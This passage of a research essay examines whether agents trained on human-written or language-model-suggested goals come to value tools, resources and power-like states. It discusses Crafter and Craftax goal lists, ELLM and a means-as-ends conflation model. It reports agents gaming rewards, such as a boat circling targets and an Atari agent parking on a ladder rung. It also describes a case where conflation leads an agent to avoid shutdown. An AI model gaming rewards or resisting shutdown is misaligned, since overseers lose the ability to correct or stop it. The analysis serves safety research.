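A uniform distribution over states also depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose the agent in the small world always has four buttons, which all do nothing in the armchair, and the state includes a log of every button it has pressed. After five presses there are 1,024 possible logs, whether the agent started with the tool or in the armchair. If every logged state gets its own independent uniform reward, the two positions have exactly the same POWER, even though the agent can still make three products with the tool and none in the armchair.

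Thorstad similarly reverses the ranking by replacing an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless idle states. The same counting argument then favours going idle.

One objection to the log example is that nobody gives an agent goals like these. People ask for a product or a seat and don't care which sequence of buttons led to it. If every log that leads to the same outcome gets the same reward, the tool again looks more valuable.

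The real world is full of records, such as security camera footage, so a complete description of it might contain something close to a log. But a camera stops recording the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imaginary log keeps branching. The example therefore doesn't show that staying alive is unimportant in realistic worlds, but it does show that the tool's advantage came from an assumption about which differences between states goals can depend on. Anyone who defends that advantage by saying that real goals have structure is no longer relying on a uniform distribution.

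Another option is to give more weight to goals with short descriptions, for instance by halving the weight for every extra bit. Adding a short instruction to swap the two rewards turns any goal that favours the armchair into one that favours the tool. If that instruction takes ten bits, the new goal has about a thousandth of the original's weight. This guarantees that goals favouring the tool get some weight, but not that they get most of it.

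Turner (2026) argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that claims about what most AI systems would do always require assumptions about how their goals are distributed and how they turn goals into plans. The environment determines which results are possible and how hard each one is to achieve, but not which one a system will choose. The essay makes the same point about plans. Saying that most successful plans are dangerous requires a distribution over plans, and choosing a uniform or length-weighted one assumes something about how the system selects them. For the same reason, a uniform distribution over goals is one hypothesis about what agents will want, not a neutral standard against which to compare human goals.

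### Options that power alone cannot rank

Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent's choices while assuming as little as possible about its goals. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent values, that every pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that, under these assumptions, no ranking of all possible options can guarantee that the agent is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked option as a lower-ranked one.

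His proof uses two kinds of influence, a veto and a boost. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please likes nine of the outcomes and dislikes one. The veto guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the boost does so only 92% of the time. An agent that is hard to please likes just one outcome. The boost gives it a 25% chance of that outcome, and the veto gives it an 11% chance. Neither kind of influence is more powerful in general, because which one helps an agent more depends on how many outcomes it likes.

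Each uniform distribution implicitly fixes how hard agents are to please. Single targets make every agent as hard to please as possible, so the boost is always worth more than the veto. With independent uniform rewards, the boost is worth only slightly more on average, at 0.568 compared with 0.545. Goals such as "have something to eat" or "own at least one diamond" are satisfied in many different states. If human goals are mostly of this kind, they are easier to satisfy than single targets, and they may make protection against a few bad outcomes more valuable than the ability to bring about one particular good one.

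A human-like goal distribution would supply the missing ranking by giving every option an average value, as any fixed distribution does. In the example, if every agent is one of the two extreme kinds, the veto has the higher average value when more than 62.5% are easy to please. But the option with the higher average value may not be the one most agents choose. If 55% are easy to please, most agents choose the veto, although the boost has the higher average value. The ranking would also hold only for the population of goals used to compute it, so the two options might rank differently for a list of Minecraft requests than for a list of office tasks.

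Some comparisons don't need such a list. Tarsney shows that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. If it lets the agent improve on the other option in every direction, an agent that is not indifferent is practically certain to choose it. The extreme case is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would rate it below any alternative, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The goal distribution therefore matters most when options involve trade-offs, such as whether to spend the agent's only iron on a pickaxe or keep it for something else.

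## Goals written by people

To find out whether people's goals lean towards materials and tools, we sort the goals they write by what each goal's wording guarantees at the moment the agent succeeds.

A goal is a resource goal if meeting it requires the agent to hold a stock of something it could save, trade or use up, such as three lumps of coal, a bundle of torches or fifty dollars. It is a capability goal if the agent must have gained a lasting ability, such as a tool, a skill or a password. All other goals are end-use goals. These include cooked meals and finished songs, but also goals like standing next to grass, which nobody wants except as a test of whether the agent follows commands.

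Standing next to a furnace is hard to classify, but it is an end-use goal under this rule. A player there can make iron tools, given a nearby table and the right materials, but the wording doesn't require a new furnace. An agent gains an ability if it builds its first furnace to meet the goal, but not if it walks back to an old one. If being near something useful were enough to make this a capability goal, standing next to a tree would count too, because trees provide wood. "Place a furnace" is a capability goal because the agent has to build one.

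The goal of reaching a dungeon level raises the same problem. Its wording covers both the first visit to a floor, which brings new creatures and materials within reach, and the tenth, which doesn't. This goal also counts as end-use. The opposite choice is defensible in both cases, so it is worth checking how much the totals depend on it.

A capability goal also doesn't have to lead to a power-like state. An iron sword gives the player a lasting ability, since it helps in fights, but no other goal on the Craftax-Classic list requires the sword.

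### Counting the goals in the crafting games

Matthews and colleagues publish every goal on their two lists but don't sort them this way. The counts below come from applying the rule to those lists and to the 22 achievements in Crafter.

| List | Goals | Resource | Capability | End-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic goals | 136 | 54 (40%) | 6 (4%) | 76 (56%) |
| Full Craftax goals | 512 | 198 (39%) | 41 (8%) | 273 (53%) |
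| Crafter achievements | 22 | 6 (27%) | 8 (36%) | 8 (36%) |

Resource and capability goals together make up 60 of the 136 goals in Craftax-Classic (44%) and 239 of the 512 in full Craftax (47%). The 239 consist of 198 for items in the pack, 17 for tools, weapons and armour, 12 for enchantments and 12 for higher levels of strength, dexterity or intelligence. The shares rise only slightly, to 50% and 51%, if we also count the borderline cases, which are standing next to a table, furnace or enchanting table and reaching any floor below the surface.

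The share of resource and capability goals depends much more on how finely the designers divided the goals. Craftax-Classic has nine separate goals for wood, from exactly one piece to exactly nine, and full Craftax continues in ranges of five up to 95–99 pieces. If each material counts only once, resource and capability goals make up 12 of 88 goals in Craftax-Classic (14%) and 51 of 324 in full Craftax (16%). But the designers also split the position goals. For example, having a tree to the left, to the right, above and below are four different goals. If we merge those too, the shares rise back to 12 of 31 (39%) and 51 of 126 (40%).

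The share of Craftax-Classic goals for which the iron pickaxe matters likewise falls from about 7% to 2% (2 of 88 goals) when we merge only the amounts, then rises to 6% (2 of 31) when we also merge the directions. None of these versions is the correct one. A figure such as 44% resource and capability goals reflects both how a list's designers divided the game into goals and what they care about.

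Many of the resource goals also ask for an exact amount, so an agent with six pieces of wood fails the goal of having five. The amount requested can greatly affect the difficulty. One trained agent held exactly two arrows in 81% of attempts but exactly three in only 1%, probably because the game produces arrows in pairs.

Both lists have a smaller share of resource goals than a uniform draw over exact pack contents, which produces almost nothing but resource goals. Their share is still larger than in a uniform draw over positions on the map, which produces none.

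### Crafter's achievements

Crafter's achievements include a larger share of resource and capability goals, 14 of 22 (64%). Six are for collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds and saplings, six are for making pickaxes and swords, and two are for placing a table and a furnace. The other eight are drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant, planting a sapling, placing a stone, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton and waking up after sleeping.

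This is nearly the same game as Craftax-Classic, but capability goals make up 36% of the 22 achievements and only 4% of the 136-goal list. A player needs a wooden pickaxe for 11 of the 22 achievements (50%), because stone, coal, iron and everything made from them depend on it. In the 136-goal list, 45 goals (33%) strictly require one. The iron pickaxe matters for only two of the 22 achievements (9%), making the pickaxe itself and collecting a diamond. A list with more capability goals therefore makes an early tool more important but has little effect on the importance of a tool near the end of the chain.

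Hafner chose the achievements to measure progress. They range widely in difficulty, so they can be used to compare weak players as well as strong ones. Some are independent of each other, to test whether an agent explores broadly, and others form chains, to test whether it explores deeply. A set of goals chosen for this purpose will naturally contain many intermediate steps, and it isn't a sample of what people playing the game want.

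### What people want from household robots

Household benchmarks come closer to that. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) began with a survey that asked 1,461 people in the United States what they wanted robots to do for them. The survey covered about 2,000 activities, drawn from how-to articles and time-use surveys, and collected fifty ratings for each on a ten-point scale. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor got the highest ratings, and recreation such as playing games got the lowest. The benchmark simulates 1,000 activities, made up of the 909 with the highest ratings and 91 from an earlier benchmark.

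The activities include around 200 kinds of cleaning and over 200 kinds of cooking. These are end-use goals under the sorting rule. Laypeople wrote the formal definitions, which describe how things should be at the end, such as the food being cooked and on a plate or the cloth being folded. Achieving these goals gives the robot no new possessions or abilities.

The survey is limited as evidence about human goals in general. Respondents rated activities that the researchers supplied, so they couldn't add "make me rich" or "learn to repair anything". The question was also about delegating work, and people may want robots to do the dull things so that they can do the others themselves. But the survey is better evidence of the tasks people would give a household robot than a list that researchers made up, and respondents strongly favored tasks other than gaining resources or capabilities.

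Some tools would still look useful to a robot trained on these activities, because the simulation includes rules such as needing sandpaper to remove rust. Li and colleagues found that most kinds of object appear in only a few activities, while several of the ten most widely needed are fluids or flexible materials. Having sandpaper therefore helps a robot with very few goals, while having water and a cloth may help with a great many. The counts are only a rough guide, because they include the objects the robot works on as well as the tools it uses. Still, they suggest that a kitchen has nothing quite like the pickaxe chain, in which each tool is the only way to get the next.

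### Why designers write down means

Designers of training tasks have practical reasons to include intermediate steps. If only the final result is rewarded, the agent may never reach it. An agent that also gets credit for collecting wood, then making a table, then a pickaxe can start learning early. Matthews and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained agents on random subsets of the Craftax goals. As the number of goals grew, one standard method did worse on most of them but got better at making a stone pickaxe. They suggest that the additional goals led the agent to explore parts of the game it would otherwise have missed.

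Another reason is that a program has to be able to check whether the agent succeeded. Craftax generates a new world for every episode, so the designers couldn't use particular scenes as goals. They chose conditions that a program can read directly from what the agent observes, such as the type of block next to the player or the number of items in the pack, which is easy to count. The list doesn't include goals like building a pleasant house or going on an interesting expedition, which would be much harder to check.

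People also put their beliefs about how to succeed into the goals they set. For example, a teacher who wants a pupil to become a good pianist assigns scales. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites an earlier study in which people training an agent gave feedback on how good each action was, although the learning program was designed for feedback on how rewarding the immediate result was.

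Goals written by people have long led agents to behave in unintended ways. In a boat-racing game, designers gave an agent points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. In another experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination learned to circle around it. A standard textbook on reinforcement learning warned in 1998 against rewarding subgoals, because an agent might achieve them without achieving the real goal.

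Listing an iron pickaxe as a separate goal for a goal-conditioned agent avoids the problem that arises when a single reward covers both means and ends. The agent gets the reward for the pickaxe only when the pickaxe is its current goal, and then it receives another goal, so it can't collect the reward repeatedly. When its goal is a diamond, it gets nothing for the pickaxe. Adding the pickaxe goal raises the pickaxe's average value because one of the goals now rewards it directly, but the rewards for the other goals stay the same.

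### Mixing reward and value

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives this problem a precise form. Let r be the true reward, which covers only what the person wants for its own sake. Let V\* be the value of each state, which also covers what the state leads to. Here it is the total amount by which future rewards exceed their long-run average when the agent acts optimally. A mistaken reward, r̂, *conflates* the two if it is a mixture of them:

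r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*

The degree of conflation, β, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the reward is correct, and at 1 the agent is rewarded only for value. Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best.

The paper's example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the means. The reward at the means is −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the end, where the reward is a large number M. After one step at the end, it returns to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, and the worst is to go to the means and stay there, receiving −1 at every step forever.

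Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01, so the agent waits 100 steps on average. Moving on then earns about 0.97 per step in the long run. The table gives the rewards when value makes up 3% of the mixture and the value of the common state is set to zero.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| End | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

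The end still gives about fifty times as much reward as the means, but the agent can be at the end only about once in a hundred steps, while it can stay at the means all the time. Under the mixed reward, staying at the means yields 1.94 per step and moving on yields about 1.00. An agent that maximises the mixed reward therefore stays at the means, which is the worst possible result under the true reward.

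With these numbers, the agent switches to staying once β passes about 2%. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, produces this outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The same degree of conflation need not be disastrous in other environments. The threshold in the example rises to about 8% if the average wait is fifteen steps instead of a hundred, and to about 58% if it is two steps. The example is dangerous because the agent can rarely return to what the person wants but can remain at the means indefinitely.

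In this set-up, the agent also has to give up the means to reach the end. This suggests that conflation causes more trouble with resources that the agent uses up than with tools that last. An agent that receives a small reward for holding money or iron loses that reward when it spends them. An agent that receives a small reward for holding an iron pickaxe can keep the pickaxe while mining diamonds with it, so the two rewards don't compete. A tool could still cause trouble if using it risked losing it.

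The same reasoning applies to the average value over goals. If an agent received that average as a reward at every step, it would be rewarded for staying in a power-like state, whatever its goal. The hints that Zou and colleagues use avoid this because they add reward when the average value rises and subtract reward when it falls, so an agent that stays where it is gets nothing from them.

### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

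Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices because they find it hard to write one down. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A program then searches for the reward function that best explains the choices, on the assumption that the person compares the rewards within the clips.

People usually care about the state in which a clip ends. Two clips might begin at the same spot in Crafter, with the player ending up with an iron pickaxe in one and nothing in the other. A person who wants diamonds would prefer the pickaxe clip because mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, even though neither clip contains a diamond. The program cannot represent this reason, so it treats holding the pickaxe as rewarding in itself.

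*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* models such a person as adding the rewards in a clip to the value V\* of its last state. It proves that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all states together, then with unlimited data the program learns V\* itself, apart from a constant, which corresponds to a β of 1. In the three-state example, the agent then always stays at the means, even when the end is worth little more than the cost of getting there. With a hundred-step wait, M only has to exceed about 1.01. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

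The proof assumes that the person knows V\* exactly, but real people's judgements of positions are noisier. The paper also acknowledges that a reward learned in practice is unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind. Even so, anyone who picks clips partly for their prospects will push the learned reward in this direction.

A 2018 paper reports a similar result for an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Climbing is a sign of progress, and the learned reward rose as the agent went up. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have received no more reward. In another game from the same experiment, an agent paced back and forth beneath a suspect's window without catching him, but the paper attributes that to a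 different error, a reward for nearly succeeding.

The top of a ladder is useful for only one goal, so it isn't a power-like state in any interesting sense. Conflation makes an agent value whatever leads to the things people want. In another of the paper's examples, it makes an agent avoid shutdown even when the person wants it to shut down, because the agent keeps collecting reward for preparing to do so. Conflation would make power-like states look more valuable especially if people's choices covered many different tasks, because tools, money and access would look promising in many clips, while each ladder would look promising in only one game. This is a reasonable prediction from the theory, but the Atari result doesn't test it.

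### What people ask AI assistants to do

Usage data from AI assistants cover far more people than any list of goals for a game. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, which gives figures from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, puts practical guidance at about 29%. Over a year, writing fell from 36% to 24% and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

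National Review reports from the same study that about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching and 4.2% concerned computer programming. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and about two thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied.

According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), guidance, writing and information were still the leading uses of ChatGPT in the second quarter of 2026, and multimedia, such as making pictures, had grown to 7.8% of messages. People were more than twice as likely to want ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task when they used it for work. Outside work, requests for information or clarification remained the largest category.

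People use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for a different mix of tasks. The Decoder reports that coding accounted for 35% of its use in February 2026, though coding was moving from the chat website to the interface programmers use to build Claude into other software. On the website, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because of winter holidays, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance were among the personal uses that grew. A goal distribution based on one company's users would therefore give programming several times the weight that another's would, and either distribution could shift noticeably within three months.

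Almost all of these requests are end-use goals for the assistant. Writing an email or answering a question about a leaking tap gives it no new resources or abilities. Tutoring does build an ability, and help with earning money or getting a job can bring in resources, but the user is the one who gains them. We have to sort these goals by what the assistant gains, because the question is what an agent might learn to value. People rarely ask an assistant to gather resources for itself.

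A capability that nobody asks for can still look valuable if people's requests depend on it. An assistant needs only the text to improve a paragraph, but to repair a large program it may need access to files, a way to run tests and permission to make changes, all of which would also help with many other programming tasks. Such access should therefore have much more instrumental value for a set of programming tasks than for a typical day of ChatGPT messages.

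It therefore matters how closely requests resemble training goals, but the usage data can't show this. They record what people asked finished products to do, not which tasks the companies used in training or how often. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI says the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses, in which an AI system is most likely to work with files, accounts and budgets over many steps.

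Training tasks probably also include a larger share of programming than everyday requests do. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score results, and a program can test code far more easily than it can judge advice about a family conflict, so programming will be more common in training if companies favour tasks they can score automatically. Everyday requests are still good evidence that people mostly want finished results, but they represent the training distribution least well for long technical tasks, where tools and access matter most.

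## ELLM: goals suggested from a description of the scene

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), in which a language model suggests goals while the agent is playing. ELLM is used early in training, before the agent has a task. Older methods for this stage reward the agent for anything new or surprising, but in a large world most new things are useless. Du and colleagues wanted the agent to practise things people might plausibly care about, such as drinking water. If the language model tends to suggest goals involving materials and tools, ELLM passes that tendency on to the agent.

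### From a scene to a reward

At every step, a short program writes a caption listing the objects in view, the object the player is facing, the items in the pack and any need such as hunger. ELLM adds the verbs the player can use and asks a language model what the player should do. In the Crafter experiments, this model was Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model, not the company's later coding agent of the same name. The model returns several short suggestions, such as "chop tree", and ELLM deletes any that the player has already achieved in the current episode.

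The agent then acts, and a second program describes the action in the same form, for example "eat cow". Another language model, SentenceBERT, turns this caption and each suggestion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the phrase. ELLM compares the vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when the phrases have less in common:

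Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

Here c is the caption of the action, g is a suggestion and E is the function that produces the vectors. With k suggestions left on the list, the reward is

R = max[Δ(c, g₁), …, Δ(c, gₖ)] if this is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is facing a tree, with a cow nearby and a sapling in its pack. The model suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "place plant". ELLM drops the third suggestion because the agent already planted a sapling earlier in the episode. The agent then chops the tree, and the caption "chop tree" has a similarity of 1 with the first suggestion and, say, 0.4 with the second. Mantiuk and Grotehans, two students who re-implemented the method, use a threshold of 0.99, so the agent earns a reward of 1. If it had eaten the cow instead, "eat cow" might have had a similarity of 0.7 with "attack cow", and the agent would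 have earned nothing. Chopping trees earns no further reward in that episode.

Some agents receive the list of suggestions as an input. Agents that don't have to learn a single value for each situation, whatever the suggestions are. Du and colleagues found no significant advantage for either version during this stage of training.

### Goals that change with the agent's possessions

The goals on the Craftax lists can have fixed probabilities, but ELLM's goals depend on the situation. For example, the language model may suggest planting a sapling, ideally only when the agent has one. Having an item can therefore lead to reward by changing which goals the model suggests.

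Rewards also add up over the episode, so an ELLM agent, unlike those of Matthews and colleagues, earns credit for being well equipped for its next goal. Suppose an agent with a wooden pickaxe is ten steps from stone and thirty steps from coal, and the language model will suggest mining each one when the agent reaches it. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Du and colleagues use, the two rewards are together worth 0.90 + 0.74 = 1.64. If the agent instead had only one of these goals, with each equally likely, the average value would be 0.82.

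A tool could thus look more valuable under ELLM than under a fixed list of the same goals, but only if the model suggests goals that require the tool and the agent can't earn the reward without it.

### What the model suggested in Crafter

Du and colleagues sorted the suggestions by whether they made sense and measured what share of the rewarded goals fell into each category. The table also includes the examples they print, grouped by kind.

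| Category | Suggested | Rewarded | Resource or capability examples | End-use examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, fits the scene and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% | chop tree | attack skeleton, place plant |
| Doesn't fit the scene | 13.6% | 1.1% | make crafting table (without wood), mine stone (without a pickaxe or away from stone) | none |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | make diamond | mine grass, attack plant |
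| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% | make wood | make path, place lava |

Four of the eleven examples are resource goals, one is a capability goal and six are end-use goals. "Mine grass" counts as end-use because it doesn't leave the agent holding anything. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate kinds of mistake, so we can't infer from the counts how often the model suggested each kind of goal. We can't infer it from the percentages either, because the 64.9% would be the same whether every sensible suggestion was to chop a tree or every one was to drink water.

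The third of rewards that went to goals against common sense probably did little to make tools more valuable, since an agent can, for example, attack a plant without carrying anything. The program that checks for success also tests only whether the agent tried the action in front of the right object, so an agent occasionally earned the reward for mining stone without having a pickaxe or getting any stone. In those cases the pickaxe has no instrumental value for the goal.

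Du and colleagues also report that the model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. They count this among the errors that language models make when they lack knowledge about a particular game. The omission is important because half of Crafter's 22 achievements depend on that tool. The wooden pickaxe therefore got no direct credit in ELLM, and an agent could discover its uses only after making one by chance.

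### What "uniform" means in the experiment

Du and colleagues replaced Crafter's all-purpose "do" button with specific combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. Most of the combinations are nonsense, such as drinking a furnace. One of the comparison methods, Uniform, samples goals from all the combinations rather than only the valid ones. In Mantiuk and Grotehans's version, it picks one goal from the whole set of actions at each step.

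If each of Crafter's 14 resource and capability achievements corresponds to one of the 260 actions, a uniform draw from the actions picks one of them about 5% of the time, compared with 64% for a uniform draw from the achievements. The share for ELLM's suggestions could easily fall between these figures. ELLM would then suggest resources and capabilities more often than a uniform draw from the actions but less often than one from the achievements.

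The Oracle condition is the closest to a uniform distribution over valid goals. It offers the agent every valid goal that fits the current scene and rewards each one once per episode. Agents trained this way unlocked about 9 achievements per episode, compared with about 6 for ELLM. ELLM left out at least one capability goal that Oracle included, for the tool that opens up more of the game than any other.

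ELLM still did much better than methods without a language model. A condition called Novelty offers every goal the agent can express, including nonsensical ones, and like ELLM rewards each goal only once per episode. It unlocked fewer than 3 achievements, as did two standard methods that reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Since Novelty and ELLM both discourage repetition, most of the difference between them presumably comes from which goals they offer. This is good evidence that a language model's choice of goals changes which skills an agent acquires, but the experiments didn't measure how the agent values its possessions.

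Du and colleagues then tested whether the early practice helped with seven specific tasks. They trained a new agent on each task and replaced half of its random exploratory moves with moves from the earlier agent. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven. Its agents had usually learned to place a table and attack cows but not to make a wooden sword.

Mining stone was so hard that every method failed when only the stone earned a reward. The researchers therefore also rewarded intermediate steps, such as making a wooden pickaxe. This added the capability goal that the language model had left out. Other designers have specified means as goals for the same practical reason.

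### The effect of paying only once

ELLM's rule against repeating goals limits how much reward an agent can earn by gathering. The agent is rewarded only for the first piece of wood it collects in an episode. When Du and colleagues removed the rule, the agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and explored little else.

The rule has mixed effects on the value of resources. It removes any direct reward for stockpiling. It also takes easy goals off the list as the episode goes on, so harder ones, including tools, can make up more of what remains. But tools often need materials that the agent has already collected once. In the researchers' version of Crafter, the table requires one piece of wood, reduced from two to make training easier. An agent that uses its first piece on a table must then chop a second tree, for no reward, before it can make a pickaxe or a sword. If the model doesn't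 suggest anything that needs the extra wood, the agent has little reason to collect it.

One of the seven later tasks was to chop four trees in a row. Du and colleagues included it because their rule discourages such repetition, and they wanted to see whether agents that receive goals as an input would do better when a command called for it.

### The effect of the prompt

The prompt lists eight valid actions: sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine. Chopping and mining mostly produce materials, and making and placing cover all the tools, the table and the furnace. The other four are about survival. Because these verbs come from the game, the prompt itself steers suggestions somewhat towards resources and capabilities. A model that keeps to the list can't suggest exploring a cave or looking at the view.

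Other features of the set-up have the opposite effect. The caption lists the items in the pack but not their quantities, and each suggestion consists of a verb and a noun, so no goal specifies an exact amount of wood, as some Craftax goals do. The caption also describes the agent as hungry whenever its food level is below the maximum, which probably leads the model to suggest eating even when the agent could wait.

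The prompt also contains two sample scenes with answers. The answers list seven goals: eat a plant, chop a tree, attack a skeleton, drink water, chop grass, attack a cow and place a plant. Chopping a tree is a resource goal, and chopping grass can be counted as one because the player gets saplings that way. The other five are end-use goals. None of the seven is to make or place a tool.

These examples overlapped heavily with the model's suggestions and probably had a large influence on them. Du and colleagues counted 51 suggestions, apparently counting each different phrase once, and 15 of them were good. Those 15 included all seven examples from the prompt. The agent earned rewards for ten good goals, six of which were in the prompt.

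At most two of the six goals from the prompt are resource goals, so at least four of the ten good goals that earned rewards were end-use. Resource and capability goals therefore make up at most 60% of the ten, slightly below their 64% share of Crafter's achievements. This rough limit ignores how often the agent achieved each goal, so the share weighted by frequency could be higher or much lower.

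A second prompt had only one sample scene, with the answers "eat plant" and "attack skeleton". Its instructions were more detailed and included using knowledge of Minecraft and favouring things the agent hadn't done before. The share of good suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, and the share of impossible ones rose from 5.0% to 24.5%. Agents trained with this prompt still explored about as well as those trained with the first. The suggestions depend strongly on how researchers phrase the prompt, so it would be a mistake to treat the output of one prompt as the language model's own goal distribution.

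### The same method in a house

Du and colleagues also tried ELLM in Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies a home. They used four rooms, each with five misplaced objects, such as a lamp, a vase or a packet of herring fillets. For each object and each possible location, ELLM asked the language model whether the object belonged there and accepted the goal if "yes" was more probable than "no", rather than letting the model write goals freely.

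The robot could then earn rewards for picking up a misplaced object and for putting it in an approved place. Putting it in place is clearly an end-use goal. The robot picks up a vase only to put it down elsewhere, so picking it up isn't a resource goal in any useful sense. The share of resource and capability goals is therefore zero. Only having an empty gripper helps with many goals, because the robot needs one before it can pick anything up.

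The model correctly rejected wrong locations in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the room. It was less reliable at recognising the right ones, which it did in 86% and 88% of cases in two rooms and 50% and 67% in the others. Some of its errors were reasonable disagreements with the people who had defined the correct locations, such as whether a vase belongs on a living-room table. In three of the four rooms, ELLM's agents put more objects in the right place early in training than agents trained with the other methods did.

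The difference between Crafter and Housekeep shows how much the share of resource goals depends on the environment and the question the model is asked. In Housekeep, the model could only answer yes or no to goals that the researchers had already written, so the difference doesn't show that it had no tendency to favor resources there.

### When the reward blurs the goals

A list of goals can affect what an agent learns only if the reward distinguishes between those goals. Du and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing the program that describes the agent's actions with a trained captioning model. Its captions were full sentences, so the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Chopping a tree then often triggered the reward for chopping grass as well. False rewards were most common among goals that shared words such as "wood" or "stone". ELLM's performance dropped but remained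 relatively good.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) tested a simplified version of ELLM, which failed more completely. This version represented each phrase by its words, ignoring their order. The researchers trained one agent to collect gold and not kill monsters, and another to kill monsters and not collect gold. The two instructions contain nearly the same words, and the agents behaved almost identically. Another method in the paper, which used a language model's feedback as the reward, produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on fighting. Two lists of goals could therefore differ greatly in how many resource goals they contain without any difference in what the agents learn.

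### Later versions

Later researchers have tried to make the suggestions fit the agent's progress. *AdaRefiner* (2023) uses feedback from the agent to improve them. After five million steps in Crafter, its agent averaged a reward of 12.9 per episode, or roughly 13 achievements. Only 11 achievements are possible without a wooden pickaxe, so the agent must have made one in many episodes. This doesn't show that the language model suggested making one, since an agent can also learn to make tools from the game's own rewards.

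Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model write a program that produces the goals, which avoids querying the model for every scene. For each situation, the program returns several goals with weights that add up to 1, and the weights change as the agent unlocks achievements. A researcher could therefore read the share of resource and capability goals at each stage of training directly from the weights. Their agents did at least as well as agents trained with ELLM and AdaRefiner, which they re-ran with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3. To save time and money, they queried the model only every 200 steps for those two methods, so some suggestions may no longer have fitted the scene.

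Designers can directly control which kinds of goals a language model favours, as Google DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 shows. In *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team, Google's Gemini model sets tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation, and a second Gemini model scores the attempts. For the survival game ASKA, the researchers instructed the task-setting model to concentrate on skills that help a player progress, including gathering resources, crafting and building. The model also had information about which skills were weak, so when the agent was bad at using the crafting menu, it set more tasks of that kind until the agent improved. The trained agent got much further through the game's technologies than the original one and built a shelter within an hour.

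The same team used the method in photorealistic worlds, where most tasks were to find things, such as a lollipop in a candy store. The researchers note that changing the prompt easily changes the distribution of tasks. In ASKA, the emphasis on resources and crafting came from their instructions, and we can't tell what Gemini would have proposed without those instructions.

To generate practice tasks for a robot, *GUILD* (2026) shows a model the task that the robot will eventually have to do, along with the objects and locations available in its training scenes. The model proposes similar tasks, guided by a ranking of how much earlier ones helped. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) applies a related idea to 256 Craftax goals, giving more practice to those that a model expects to help with others. Both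 methods favour goals that are useful to practise, but achieving such a goal may not leave the agent with anything useful. For example, moving a cup may teach a robot to move a bowl without giving it any new possession.

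## OMNI and other language-model judgements of which goals are worth training

ELLM asks a language model to think up goals. A language model can also choose among goals that already exist. Designers supply a pool of goals, and the model's judgements raise or lower the probability of each one:

new p(g) = p(g) · w(g) / Σ p(h) · w(h)

Here w(g) is the weight that the judgement gives to goal g, and the sum runs over every goal h in the pool.

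A language model that proposes goals can leave one out entirely, as ELLM's did with the wooden pickaxe. When a model instead reweights a pool of goals, a low weight makes a goal rare, and only a weight of zero removes it. But reweighting can't add a goal that the designers left out. If their pool leans towards materials and tools, the model can only strengthen or weaken that lean.

### Learnable and interesting

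In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) chose goals that were both interesting and learnable, meaning neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the moment. They used statistics from the training run to judge whether a goal was learnable and a language model to judge whether it was interesting.

The measure of learnability is *learning progress*, the speed at which the agent's success rate on a goal is changing. At regular intervals the program tests the agent on every goal and corrects for luck:

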